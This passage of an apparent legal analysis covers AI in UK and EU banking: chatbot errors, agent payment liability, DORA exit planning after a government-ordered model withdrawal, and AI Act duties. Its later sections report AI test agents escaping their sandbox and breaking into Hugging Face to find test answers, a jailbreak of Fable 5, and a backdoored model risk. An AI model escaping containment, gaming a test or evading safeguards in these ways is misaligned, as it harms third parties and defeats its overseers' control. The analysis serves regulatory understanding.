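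The argument for a separately responsible chatbot is even weaker in the UK. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, cites the Law Commission's view that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Even if a court did hold the chatbot responsible, it would have no money to pay the customer. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the UK's competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators work together, has taken the same position on AI agents. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises it as a rule that "my agent did it" is no defence. The DRCF's own paper, also called *The future of agentic AI*, adds that people may struggle in practice to contest an agent's decision to refuse a refund. A customer who queries the £10 fee through the subsidiary's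 chat assistant could easily have this problem.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

If the EU bank's own assistant made the same mistake, the Consumer Duty would not apply, but the AI Act would. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. They must be told clearly, and no later than the first interaction. The provider may omit this notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI.

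The duty falls on the bank if it built the assistant, and on the vendor if the bank bought a finished product. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

An assistant that identifies itself as AI but misstates a fee still complies with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires that disclosure but not accurate answers. Customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the accuracy requirements for those uses do not apply either. EU consumer law on misleading practices would cover the wrong answer instead, and the bank would be responsible for it.

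The notice may lead a few careful customers to check what they read, but it is unlikely to do much more. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants at the London law firm's June event largely dismissed disclosure as a way to protect consumers, partly because people do not read or understand it. They thought the Consumer Duty would work better. According to Albu, the FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and to back them with operational safeguards.

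### The agent pays the builder

A customer who receives wrong information has some time to discover the mistake, but an AI agent can spend the customer's money before anyone has read its answer. Suppose a builder sends a customer of the UK subsidiary an invoice for £4,800, although the work is unfinished. The customer tells an AI agent to "deal with the builder's invoice", intending it to query the bill. The agent pays it by bank transfer within seconds. The builder honestly believes the money is due and will not return it.

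Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the customer's right to a refund depends mainly on whether she authorised the payment. A payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form she agreed with her bank. If she did not consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She must report the payment promptly, and within 13 months at most. The bank can charge her up to £35 in some cases, for example after the theft of a card. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details. EU law is almost the same, but the limit is €50.

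The legislators had in mind a thief using someone's card or a customer typing in a payment, and a payment made by an agent is neither. The law allows a customer to consent in advance to a series of payments, so an agent's payment can be authorised even if she never saw it, depending on the permission she gave.

| Permission the customer gave the agent | Did she authorise the £4,800? | Refund under payment law? |
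|---|---|---|
| May pay only after she approves each payment on her phone, but pays without asking | No | Yes |
| May pay up to £500 at a time without asking | No | Yes |
| May pay any bill up to £5,000 without asking | Probably yes | Probably not |

The last row is the hard case because the customer agreed that the agent could make payments of this kind but never wanted this one. If the agent were a person, the law of agency would bind her to what it did within the authority she gave it, and sometimes beyond that if she had led others to believe it had more. But participants in the Clifford Chance discussion pointed out that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to software that is not a legal person. A court would probably treat the agent as a tool the customer used to give her order, and would then look more at what she had agreed with the bank about consent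 than at what she had in mind.

A clear limit settles many disputes, though it can produce odd results. The Clifford Chance notes give the example of an agent that buys a product for £202 when the customer has set a limit of £200. The refund rules apply to whole payments, so the bank probably has to refund all £202, not just the extra £2. The notes record the views of unnamed participants at an event sponsored by a law firm, so they are better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of what a court would decide. The worry that agents are moving from fixed limits towards open-ended conversation seems well founded, because it is much harder to decide whether "deal with" means "pay" than whether £4,800 is more than £500.

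Since October 2024, a separate UK rule has required banks to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The rule does not help the customer here, because the builder is honest. If the invoice had been fake and the agent had paid it, she could have argued that she was the victim of fraud. But the rule covers deceiving a consumer, and it is unclear whether deceiving her software is enough.

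### When the bank runs the agent

If the subsidiary runs the agent, one company knows the limit, holds the conversation and makes the payment. In a dispute, it must prove that the payment was properly authenticated and that no technical fault affected it. A record that the agent used the customer's account is not necessarily enough to prove that she consented. Banks must also normally authenticate a customer who makes an online payment, for example by asking her to confirm the amount and payee on her phone. If a bank skips a required check, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently.

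Where payment law gives no refund, the Consumer Duty may still lead to one. The subsidiary could foresee that an agent would sometimes misread a vague instruction, and it could have made the agent ask before paying anyone for the first time. If the customer had given the agent general permission to pay up to £5,000, she would have a good argument for redress. However, the Duty sets no next-day deadline for a refund, and the subsidiary could reply that she chose the higher limit after a clear warning. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's guidance for consumers presents both approving each payment and setting limits in advance as possible ways to give an agent authority. A bank is therefore not careless merely because it offers preset limits.

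According to Albu, the FCA also expects firms to be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks follow, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. One simple control would be to hold any payment over £1,000 to a new payee for an hour. This would have saved the £4,800 if the customer had read the notification.

### When a technology company runs the agent

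Now suppose the customer uses an agent that runs on the same foundation model but comes from an outside technology company. If the company is licensed to start payments from accounts at other firms (payment initiation), the law covers this case fairly well. The customer asks her own bank for the refund. The bank must pay it if the payment was unauthorised, and can then recover the money from the technology company if that company was responsible. The company must prove that its part of the process worked, may not change the amount or payee the customer specified, and must carry insurance or a similar guarantee against such claims.

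PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on an American banking conference, notes that a bank may have evidence of what a shopping agent spent but not of what the shopper authorised. If the customer set her £500 limit in the technology company's app, the subsidiary receives an order for £4,800 with nothing visibly wrong. It may then have to refund her because the payment exceeded a limit it did not know about. It would be better to record the limit at the bank as well. Variable recurring payments in the UK already work this way. The customer authenticates once and sets a maximum for each payment and each period, and the bank can refuse anything above those limits.

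If the company has no licence, its agent may log in with the customer's own password. The bank could then argue that she was grossly negligent in sharing it, and she might lose the entire £4,800. Royal Bank of Canada has decided to block outside personal agents from its online banking altogether, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). A UK bank could block an unlicensed agent too, but it must give licensed payment companies access unless it has good evidence of fraud or unauthorised use. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls.

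American law is harsher on the customer. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic payments, a customer who gives another person the means to use her account is fully liable for payments that exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised to make them. A court would have to decide whether this rule covers a company that runs an AI agent. If it does, the American customer with a £500 limit would have no right to a refund from her bank, although the British customer would.

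### When the technology company needs authorisation

The FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in finance in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026. Stan reports that some products will need authorisation from the first day, and others will need it later as their makers add functions that let an agent act instead of only giving information. Albu's list of activities that may require authorisation includes payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice.

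The agent that paid the builder is a clear case of payment initiation, which means starting a payment, at the customer's request, from an account that another firm holds. The Payment Services Regulations exempt companies that only provide technical support for payments and never hold the money, but the exemption expressly excludes payment initiation. The FCA can therefore say that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Providing payment services without authorisation is a criminal offence.

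Whether the payment company is licensed matters most to a customer who gave her agent a general permission. A licensed company is subject to the Consumer Duty, so she may have a case for redress even though she authorised the payment. The FCA can punish a company for operating without a licence, but cannot hold that company to the Duty's standards for how it treated her.

A company can also cause the same loss while staying on the lawful side of the boundary. Suppose its agent reads the invoice, wrongly tells the customer that she owes £4,800, and fills in the payment for her to approve. She glances at it and approves it in her bank's app. Because she authorised the payment, the bank owes her nothing under payment law. The company has arguably only provided information, in which case it needs no licence and is not subject to the Duty. The UK has no AI Act, and the EU's would only require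 the agent to identify itself as AI. This is a gap, because the company was best able to prevent the mistake. General consumer law might give her a claim in some cases, but Mills cites the Law Commission's view that how well this law works for AI depends on the context, and that it may need reform.

In research for the Mills Review, around 26% of UK adults said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. Mills recommended that within three to six months of July 2026 the FCA review how such tools operate outside its remit, and then decide whether to change its guidance or ask the government to change that remit. Payment law may also change. The Clifford Chance participants understood that the Treasury would cover payments made by AI agents in its planned reform of payments regulation.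 These payments are still uncommon, and OpenAI has withdrawn the checkout feature that had attracted the most attention.

### What Parliament asked for and what the FCA published

The FCA's 2026 publications followed criticism from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. In January, the committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers must have about the systems they are responsible for. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) gives the deadline for this guidance as the end of 2026.

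The FCA launched the Mills Review in the same month and published it in July. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the existing framework was sound but would come under strain as AI took over more of the work. The review describes five roles a person can have alongside AI and assesses how well the main conduct rules work in each.

| Person's role | What the AI does | Senior Managers regime | Consumer Duty |
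|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well | Works well |
| Collaborator | Shares the work | Works well | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Works well if people really challenge the AI | Works well, with some questions about fair value |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | Oversight becomes harder | Consent and understanding become harder to prove |
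| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | Meaningful control is hard to prove | Existing forms of consent may be inadequate |

The customer who approves each payment on her phone is an approver, and the one who lets the agent pay any bill up to £5,000 is an observer. The bank's staff are also observers of the chat assistant, because nobody reads its answers before customers do. The table's assessment of the chat assistant is perhaps too pessimistic, since a bank can check a stated fee against its price list however independent the assistant is. Its assessment of the payment agent is more convincing, because the bank has no such list of what each customer intended.

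The FCA then published the page *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its testing programmes. According to LawFuel, the examples concern the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They are meant to help firms apply the existing rules, and the FCA still does not intend to write rules specifically for AI. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that by the end of November the FCA was also telling firms that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA is planning a fuller framework for agents, which PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) says will cover an agent's identity, delegated authority, accountability and the execution of transactions.

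### Do senior managers know what is expected of them?

The regulators say the Senior Managers regime already covers AI, including AI from suppliers, and the FCA repeated this in its November statement. Mills found that no firm had argued for a different model of accountability. Whether a manager is blamed depends on whether they took reasonable steps, as in the case of Carlos Abarca at TSB.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, disagrees that this is clear enough. In Investment Week's *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026), he criticised the FCA's October examples for doing little to clarify what the regulator expects. *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, also treats the meaning of "reasonable steps" as an open question. The review itself partly agrees, acknowledging that opaque and changing models could make it harder for the regulator to identify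 who was responsible for the results of an AI's decisions, and that clearer guidance could give managers more confidence.

The regulators' best argument is that the test concerns the manager's conduct, so it does not need rewriting for each technology. An executive can set a spending limit, demand test results, read them and stop the agent if the results get worse, all without being able to explain how a foundation model works. A detailed list of steps would date quickly, since developers released more than 20 frontier models while Mills was working on the review. Managers would also be tempted to complete the list and stop thinking. The regulator bears some of the uncertainty too. Parliament dropped a plan to make managers prove their innocence, so the regulator has to prove that a manager fell short. Mills adds that personal liability discourages firms from treating fines as a normal cost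 of moving fast.

The critics' best argument is that managers can learn from a general test what a regulator will examine, but not how much is enough. Suppose the subsidiary's agent makes 200,000 payments a month and one in 10,000, or 20 a month, is unwanted. That is possibly fewer than the customers would have made by mistake themselves. An executive could lower the number by requiring approval above £1,000, but many customers would then find the agent useless. The FCA has published no figure for an acceptable error rate or a sensible limit. The executive may learn what is acceptable only from an enforcement decision, and Abarca's came five years after TSB's failure. A cautious executive might reasonably refuse to approve an agent that would have helped most customers.

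The critics are unconvincing about the wrong fee. Somebody should have removed an old leaflet and checked the assistant's answers, and an executive who made no arrangements for this would fail the test under any reading. The critics' case is much stronger for the payment agent. The FCA could meet most of their objection without a new rule by publishing worked examples that give real figures for an agent's limits and error rate, and state what the executive knew and whether the regulator considered the steps taken reasonable. This would also come closer to what the Treasury Committee requested. The risk is that every bank would copy the figures, even where its customers needed lower limits.

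Until the FCA publishes something of the kind, an executive's best protection is a record made when the decision is made. The executive who approves the payment agent should be able to produce a dated note explaining why the limit is £5,000 instead of £500, which tests support that limit, and how many unwanted payments would lead the bank to switch the agent off.

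## A government order takes the model away

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The data centres were running normally and the models were no less accurate than the day before. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, late on Friday evening in Europe. It barred foreign nationals anywhere from access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's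 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things. A bank's lawyers could hardly have predicted the order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had published three opinions since 2009 advising that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

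The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 then became available again worldwide, but the Atlantic Council reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. A European bank that had been using Mythos 5 could not be sure of getting it back.

No bank appears to have said publicly that the withdrawal disrupted its services. The complaints in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) came from cybersecurity and technology companies. Banks probably had too little time to approve such new models for important work, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Any bank that did have trouble also had little reason to say so. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that JPMorgan removed Claude from its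 approved tools in Hong Kong that same month, but because of licensing terms.

*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, a Risk.net article, reports that the episode still pushed banks outside the United States to look for additional suppliers, and that some European regulators had privately raised concerns about concentration.

Banks cannot easily judge how likely another withdrawal is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, notes that the US government has not published its framework for reviewing advanced models, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power under the AI Act to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses serious risks.

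### Can anyone be blamed?

Suppose the bank uses the withdrawn model to check mortgage documents. The model reads payslips, tax returns and valuation reports and lists anything missing or inconsistent. An employee then decides whether to lend. When the bank loses the model, applications pile up, and some applicants may lose the house they wanted to buy because the bank's loan offer comes too late.

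The developer broke no rule by obeying the order. The AI Act does not require a developer to keep its model available. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire not peace treaty* points out that such orders carry criminal penalties, so the developer had little choice. The cloud provider's computers were working.

The US government caused the interruption, but European financial regulators have no authority over that government, and customers can challenge its order only in American courts. Mayer Brown describes a lawsuit in which one of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The company asked the court to cancel the order, but cancelling it would not in itself compensate anyone.

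None of the three bodies of law binds the government, which was best able to prevent the interruption. European legislators could not close this gap. They can only require banks to prepare for the loss of a model, so the bank is the only party that a European regulator could realistically punish.

### Exit strategies under DORA and the UK rules

Article 28(8) of DORA requires a bank to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. Mortgage lending is a large part of this bank's business, so its document review very likely qualifies. The bank must identify alternatives, plan how to move to another supplier or bring the work in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. It must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business activities, breaking other rules, or harming the continuity or quality of its service to customers.

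Read literally, this standard is very demanding, since almost any sudden change of model causes some disruption. Another part of DORA requires a bank to apply the rules in proportion to its size and risks, so a supervisor would probably not object to a day or two of delay. The bank could also argue that it never left the contract, because the developer only suspended the service. But Article 28(8) separately requires contingency measures for any material risk to the continuous supply of the service, and a government order easily qualifies as such a risk.

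DORA also requires the contract to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere. This works well when the two companies disagree over price. But after an export order, the developer must by law stop providing the service immediately, so an exit plan that relies on a six-month transition would not work.

The UK subsidiary faces similar expectations. For material outsourcing, the PRA expects one exit plan for an orderly departure and another for a "stressed exit", such as when a supplier suddenly fails. It has no preferred method for a stressed exit and is mainly concerned that important services continue. The subsidiary should also check that its plan and its parent's do not rely on the same employees, because both companies would need them at the same time.

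### Concentration risk

Article 29 of DORA requires the bank to consider, before it signs the contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it would be buying several important services from the same supplier or from closely connected ones. The bank must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. If the supplier is outside the EU, the bank must consider data protection and how effectively the supplier's country enforces its law. The article does not mention the risk that the country's government will stop the service, though a sensible assessment would now include it.

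DORA sets no limit on how much a bank may buy from one supplier. The bank in this case uses one foundation model for fraud checks, credit decisions, customer questions and mortgage documents, and it may keep doing so if it has assessed and prepared for the risk. The PRA likewise expects firms to assess and manage their reliance on suppliers that are hard or impossible to replace.

A bank can follow all of this and still have the same weakness as its competitors. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes research, published by the European Central Bank, that found the same technology can expose financial firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. If 50 banks name the same fallback model, each plan is reasonable on its own, but the model's developer may not have enough computing capacity for all 50 on the same morning.

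### Why a model is harder to replace than data

When a bank moves its records to another company's computers, it can check that every file arrived intact. It cannot move a rented model, because it never had a copy. The bank keeps its documents and its prompts (the written instructions it gave the model), but must get a different model to do the same job with them.

The old prompts may not work well with a different model. Staff have usually adjusted them over months to suit one model, for example by adding a sentence to stop it confusing gross and net pay. Another model may not need that sentence but may misread overtime instead. It may also format its answers differently, so that the bank's application cannot find the figures it needs.

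The bank's test results also apply only to the old model. Suppose that model missed 3% of the inconsistencies in a set of old files, mostly in handwritten documents, so the bank sent every handwritten document to an employee. A replacement might also miss 3%, but mostly in foreign tax returns, which the existing safeguard would not catch. The bank's independent staff have to validate the new combination of model, prompts and safeguards, and the responsible committee has to approve it.

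### Nineteen days with and without a standby

A bank can do most of this work before it needs the replacement. Suppose it receives 400 mortgage files each working day and its staff can review 160 of them by hand. The first working day without the model is Monday 15 June.

| | Tested standby | No standby |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model, check the supplier and sign a contract | Done in advance | 15–19 June |
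| Rewrite the prompts and adapt the application | Done in advance | 22–25 June |
| Test on old files | Repeated on 15 June | 26 June–3 July |
| Validate independently | Done in advance | 6–15 July |
| Approve | 16 June | 16–17 July |
| Replacement starts work | 17 June | 20 July |
| Working days without any model | 2 | 12, because the old model returns on 1 July |
| Files waiting at the end of that period | 480 | 2,880 |
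| Longest wait for a review | 1.2 working days | 7.2 working days |

These durations are illustrative, and a bank in an emergency would work faster. But even if it halved every step, its replacement would be ready around midday on 1 July, just as the old model returned. Nobody knew in June that the order would last only 19 days. If it had continued, the bank without a standby would have had 6,000 files waiting by 20 July, and the longest wait would have been 15 working days.

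The bank pays for the standby even in years when it is not needed, because it must keep the second contract in force and repeat the tests whenever either developer changes its model. It could save money by using an older model from the developer of its main model as the standby. That would have been enough in June, because the order covered only two of Anthropic's models, but it would not help if the developer went out of business.

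The bank should also test the original model again before switching back. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with more safeguards, and that an older model, Opus 4.8, would handle requests that triggered its security controls. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable 5's performance had declined. A bank with a working standby can spend a week on these tests, but one with 2,880 files waiting will be tempted to skip them.

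### Force majeure clauses

A force majeure clause excuses a company from its contract when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. Such clauses commonly list acts of government, so the developer would probably owe the bank nothing for the 19 days. The bank's right to stop paying for the model during that time depends on the clause's wording. Many clauses let either side end the contract only after a longer interruption, often 30 days or more, so 19 days would not have been enough.

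English law has no general rule of force majeure, so it protects a party only as far as the contract provides. In 2024, in a shipping dispute that arose from US sanctions, the UK Supreme Court held that a duty to make reasonable efforts to overcome a force majeure event does not oblige a company to accept something different from what the contract promised, unless the contract clearly requires it. By the same reasoning, a developer probably need not offer a different model in place of the one it withdrew. A bank that wants an older model as a substitute, at no extra cost, should put that in the contract.

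French law's general rule excuses a company only if it could not reasonably have foreseen the event when it signed the contract. A developer that signed in May 2026 could easily meet this condition, but one that signs today would find it harder because people in the industry now know that such orders happen.

The clause is also easier to use against foreign customers than against American ones. The order prohibited the developer from serving a European bank but not from serving US citizens, so an American bank could argue that it lost the model because the developer could not check nationality.

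None of this protects the bank from its own supervisor, because a force majeure clause binds only the companies that signed it.

### Is it fair to expect a substitute?

Banks can reasonably complain that these rules assume a market with plenty of alternatives. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and several of them are subject to the same government. DW reports that in the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A European bank that lost Fable 5 and turned to OpenAI's newest model would probably not have got that either. Fining a bank for lacking a substitute does not help it get one if nobody sells it. In CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Nadia Kadhim of the research organisation Aithos warned that necessary services in Europe could stop "at the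 whim of the American government".

DORA and the PRA require the service to continue, but they don't require an equally good model. People could review the mortgage documents, as they did long before foundation models existed. A weaker model would also do for much of this work. If it missed 6% of inconsistencies instead of 3%, the bank could have employees check more of the files until the better model returned. An open-weight model on the bank's own servers might be even weaker, but it would keep running after an order to cut off remote access. After the withdrawal, the consultancy Gartner advised companies to separate the processes that could switch to another model from those that depended on the most advanced capabilities.

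The complaint is stronger for that second group. A bank might use a model like Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own software that neither its staff nor an older model could find. The bank cannot keep a manual version of work that people could never do. A supervisor should accept that such work will stop for a while, provided the bank has not made an essential service depend on it.

Mortgage documents are a much easier case, but only while the bank still has people who can review them manually. If it had let all its reviewers go once the model worked well, 4,800 files would have been waiting on 1 July instead of 2,880, and it would have no good answer to a supervisor who asked why. A bank that kept enough reviewers, had them work without the model for a day every few months, and put the most urgent house purchases first would have a good defence, even if some applicants waited more than a week.

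## A developer's own test harms a platform the bank relies on

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of GPT, lost control of an internal test and harmed a company that had no part in it. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, and had reduced their safeguards to do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that AI agents running on these models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

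Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models that other companies download. In the hypothetical case, the platform could not rule out tampering so quickly.

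### The bank suspends its service

The bank uses an open-weight model to read the identity documents of people applying for an account. The company that trained the model published its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on the platform, where anyone may copy them for free. The bank runs its copy on its own servers.

One weekend, a developer the bank has never dealt with loses control of a test, and the developer's agents break into the platform. The bank installs a new version of its model that weekend. On Monday it suspends the service and hires specialists to check the files. They find nothing wrong, and the service resumes on Friday. By then, 2,000 people have waited up to four days for an account, and the bank has spent €60,000 on specialists and overtime.

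The suspension is reasonable because an intruder who alters a model's parameters may be able to make it accept certain forged passports while working normally in nearly every other case. The bank might have avoided most of the delay by using a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the company that trained the model lists the correct hash on its own website, the bank can compare it with the hash of its own copy in minutes. A hash listed on the platform is weaker evidence, because an intruder might have replaced it along with the file.

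### What resilience law expects when there is no supplier

DORA's contract rules don't help a bank that downloads a model once and runs it itself. The bank has only a licence, and open-weight licences usually offer the model "as is", without warranty or liability. The AI Act also exempts developers of most free and open-source models from the duty to provide documentation to those who build on them.

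DORA's duties to test systems and plan for their loss still apply, and the bank must approve changes before making them. A supplementary EU regulation from 2024 requires banks to track the open-source libraries behind critical functions and, as far as feasible, to analyse and test open-source software before using it. A programmer can check ordinary source code for anything suspicious, but nobody can reliably do this with a model's billions of parameters, so the bank has to depend more on testing the model's behaviour and knowing where the file came from.

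A supervisor would therefore ask why the bank installed a new version on the same weekend it downloaded it. If the bank had kept the previous version, which it had already tested, it could have gone back to it on Monday morning. It also needed enough staff to read identity documents by hand. The bank could have taken both precautions without a supplier's cooperation, so the lack of a contract does little to excuse a four-day suspension.

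The platform may be an ICT supplier even though the model is not. DORA's definition of an ICT service doesn't mention payment, so a free service could qualify. If the bank's servers fetch the model from the platform whenever they restart, the bank arguably uses a continuing service. A free account is unlikely to offer the contract terms that DORA requires for a critical function. The bank can avoid the problem by keeping a tested copy of the model in its own storage.

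The UK subsidiary is in much the same position. The outsourcing rules hardly fit a file it downloaded for free, but if opening accounts is an important business service, the subsidiary must be able to stay within its impact tolerance whatever the software cost.

Free software gives the bank more control in exchange for this extra work, because no developer can update the bank's copy without its knowledge.

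### Article 55 and the Commission's powers

The developer that ran the test was best able to prevent the break-in. Article 55 of the AI Act may give it an enforceable duty to do so if it sells a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

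The provider of such a model must evaluate it, partly by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among the risks these providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act applies to American developers if they sell their models in the EU.

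Article 55 therefore requires roughly the kind of testing that went wrong at OpenAI. A developer could say that it was only trying to measure a danger, as the law requires. But the article also requires it to reduce the risks that its development work creates, and a test of hacking skills obviously creates such a risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine for a large developer is again 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million on a turnover of €20 billion.

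The date of the break-in may matter because the article on fines took effect about three weeks later, although the duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something it did in July. The Commission would have a safer case if it found that poor risk assessment had continued into August, or that OpenAI had given incomplete answers to its questions.

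Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office has already sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Anthropic received a request because a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies.

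### Does the research exemption cover the test?

Both companies may argue that the AI Act does not apply to these tests, because Article 2 has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but that exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

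The wording of Article 2(8) gives developers a good argument. OpenAI says the main cause was an internal research model that it never intended to release. If a model never goes on sale, any test of it counts as testing before sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and OpenAI intended the agents to stay inside. Developers can also argue that companies may test less if a failed test can lead to a fine.

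The Commission's best reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol may already have been on the EU market, in which case tests of it were no longer tests before sale. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that this model also took part, and contrasted it with the "pre-release" model. Article 55 also mentions risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models similarly treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. Stanciuc's article reports that people familiar with the inquiry think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

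Article 2(6) is a weaker defence for a company that sells AI. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, points out that this exemption applies only when research is the sole purpose. OpenAI ran the test partly to decide which safeguards its products needed, so its purpose was at least partly commercial. But a developer needs only one of the two exemptions, and Article 2(8) doesn't require research to be the sole purpose.

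The Commission probably has the better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, but not about the internal model, which did more of the damage. OpenAI says the internal model's agents carried out most of the break-in, while GPT-5.6 Sol's agents repeated one part of it and copied some private test data. If the Commission loses on the internal model, a developer could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by never selling it. That would leave a gap in the bank's case, because no financial rule applies to the developer's test either. Article 55 closes that gap if the Commission's reading wins.

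### The lawsuits in California

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which do not depend on the AI Act. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

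OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to reports it had published and safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more to prevent another break-in than a $400,000 penalty.

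Bonta argues in the complaint that businesses should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. The bank in the hypothetical case has borne that cost, but this kind of lawsuit would not repay it. Bonta wants OpenAI to return money it improperly obtained and give up profits from the alleged violations, but the bank never paid the developer anything.

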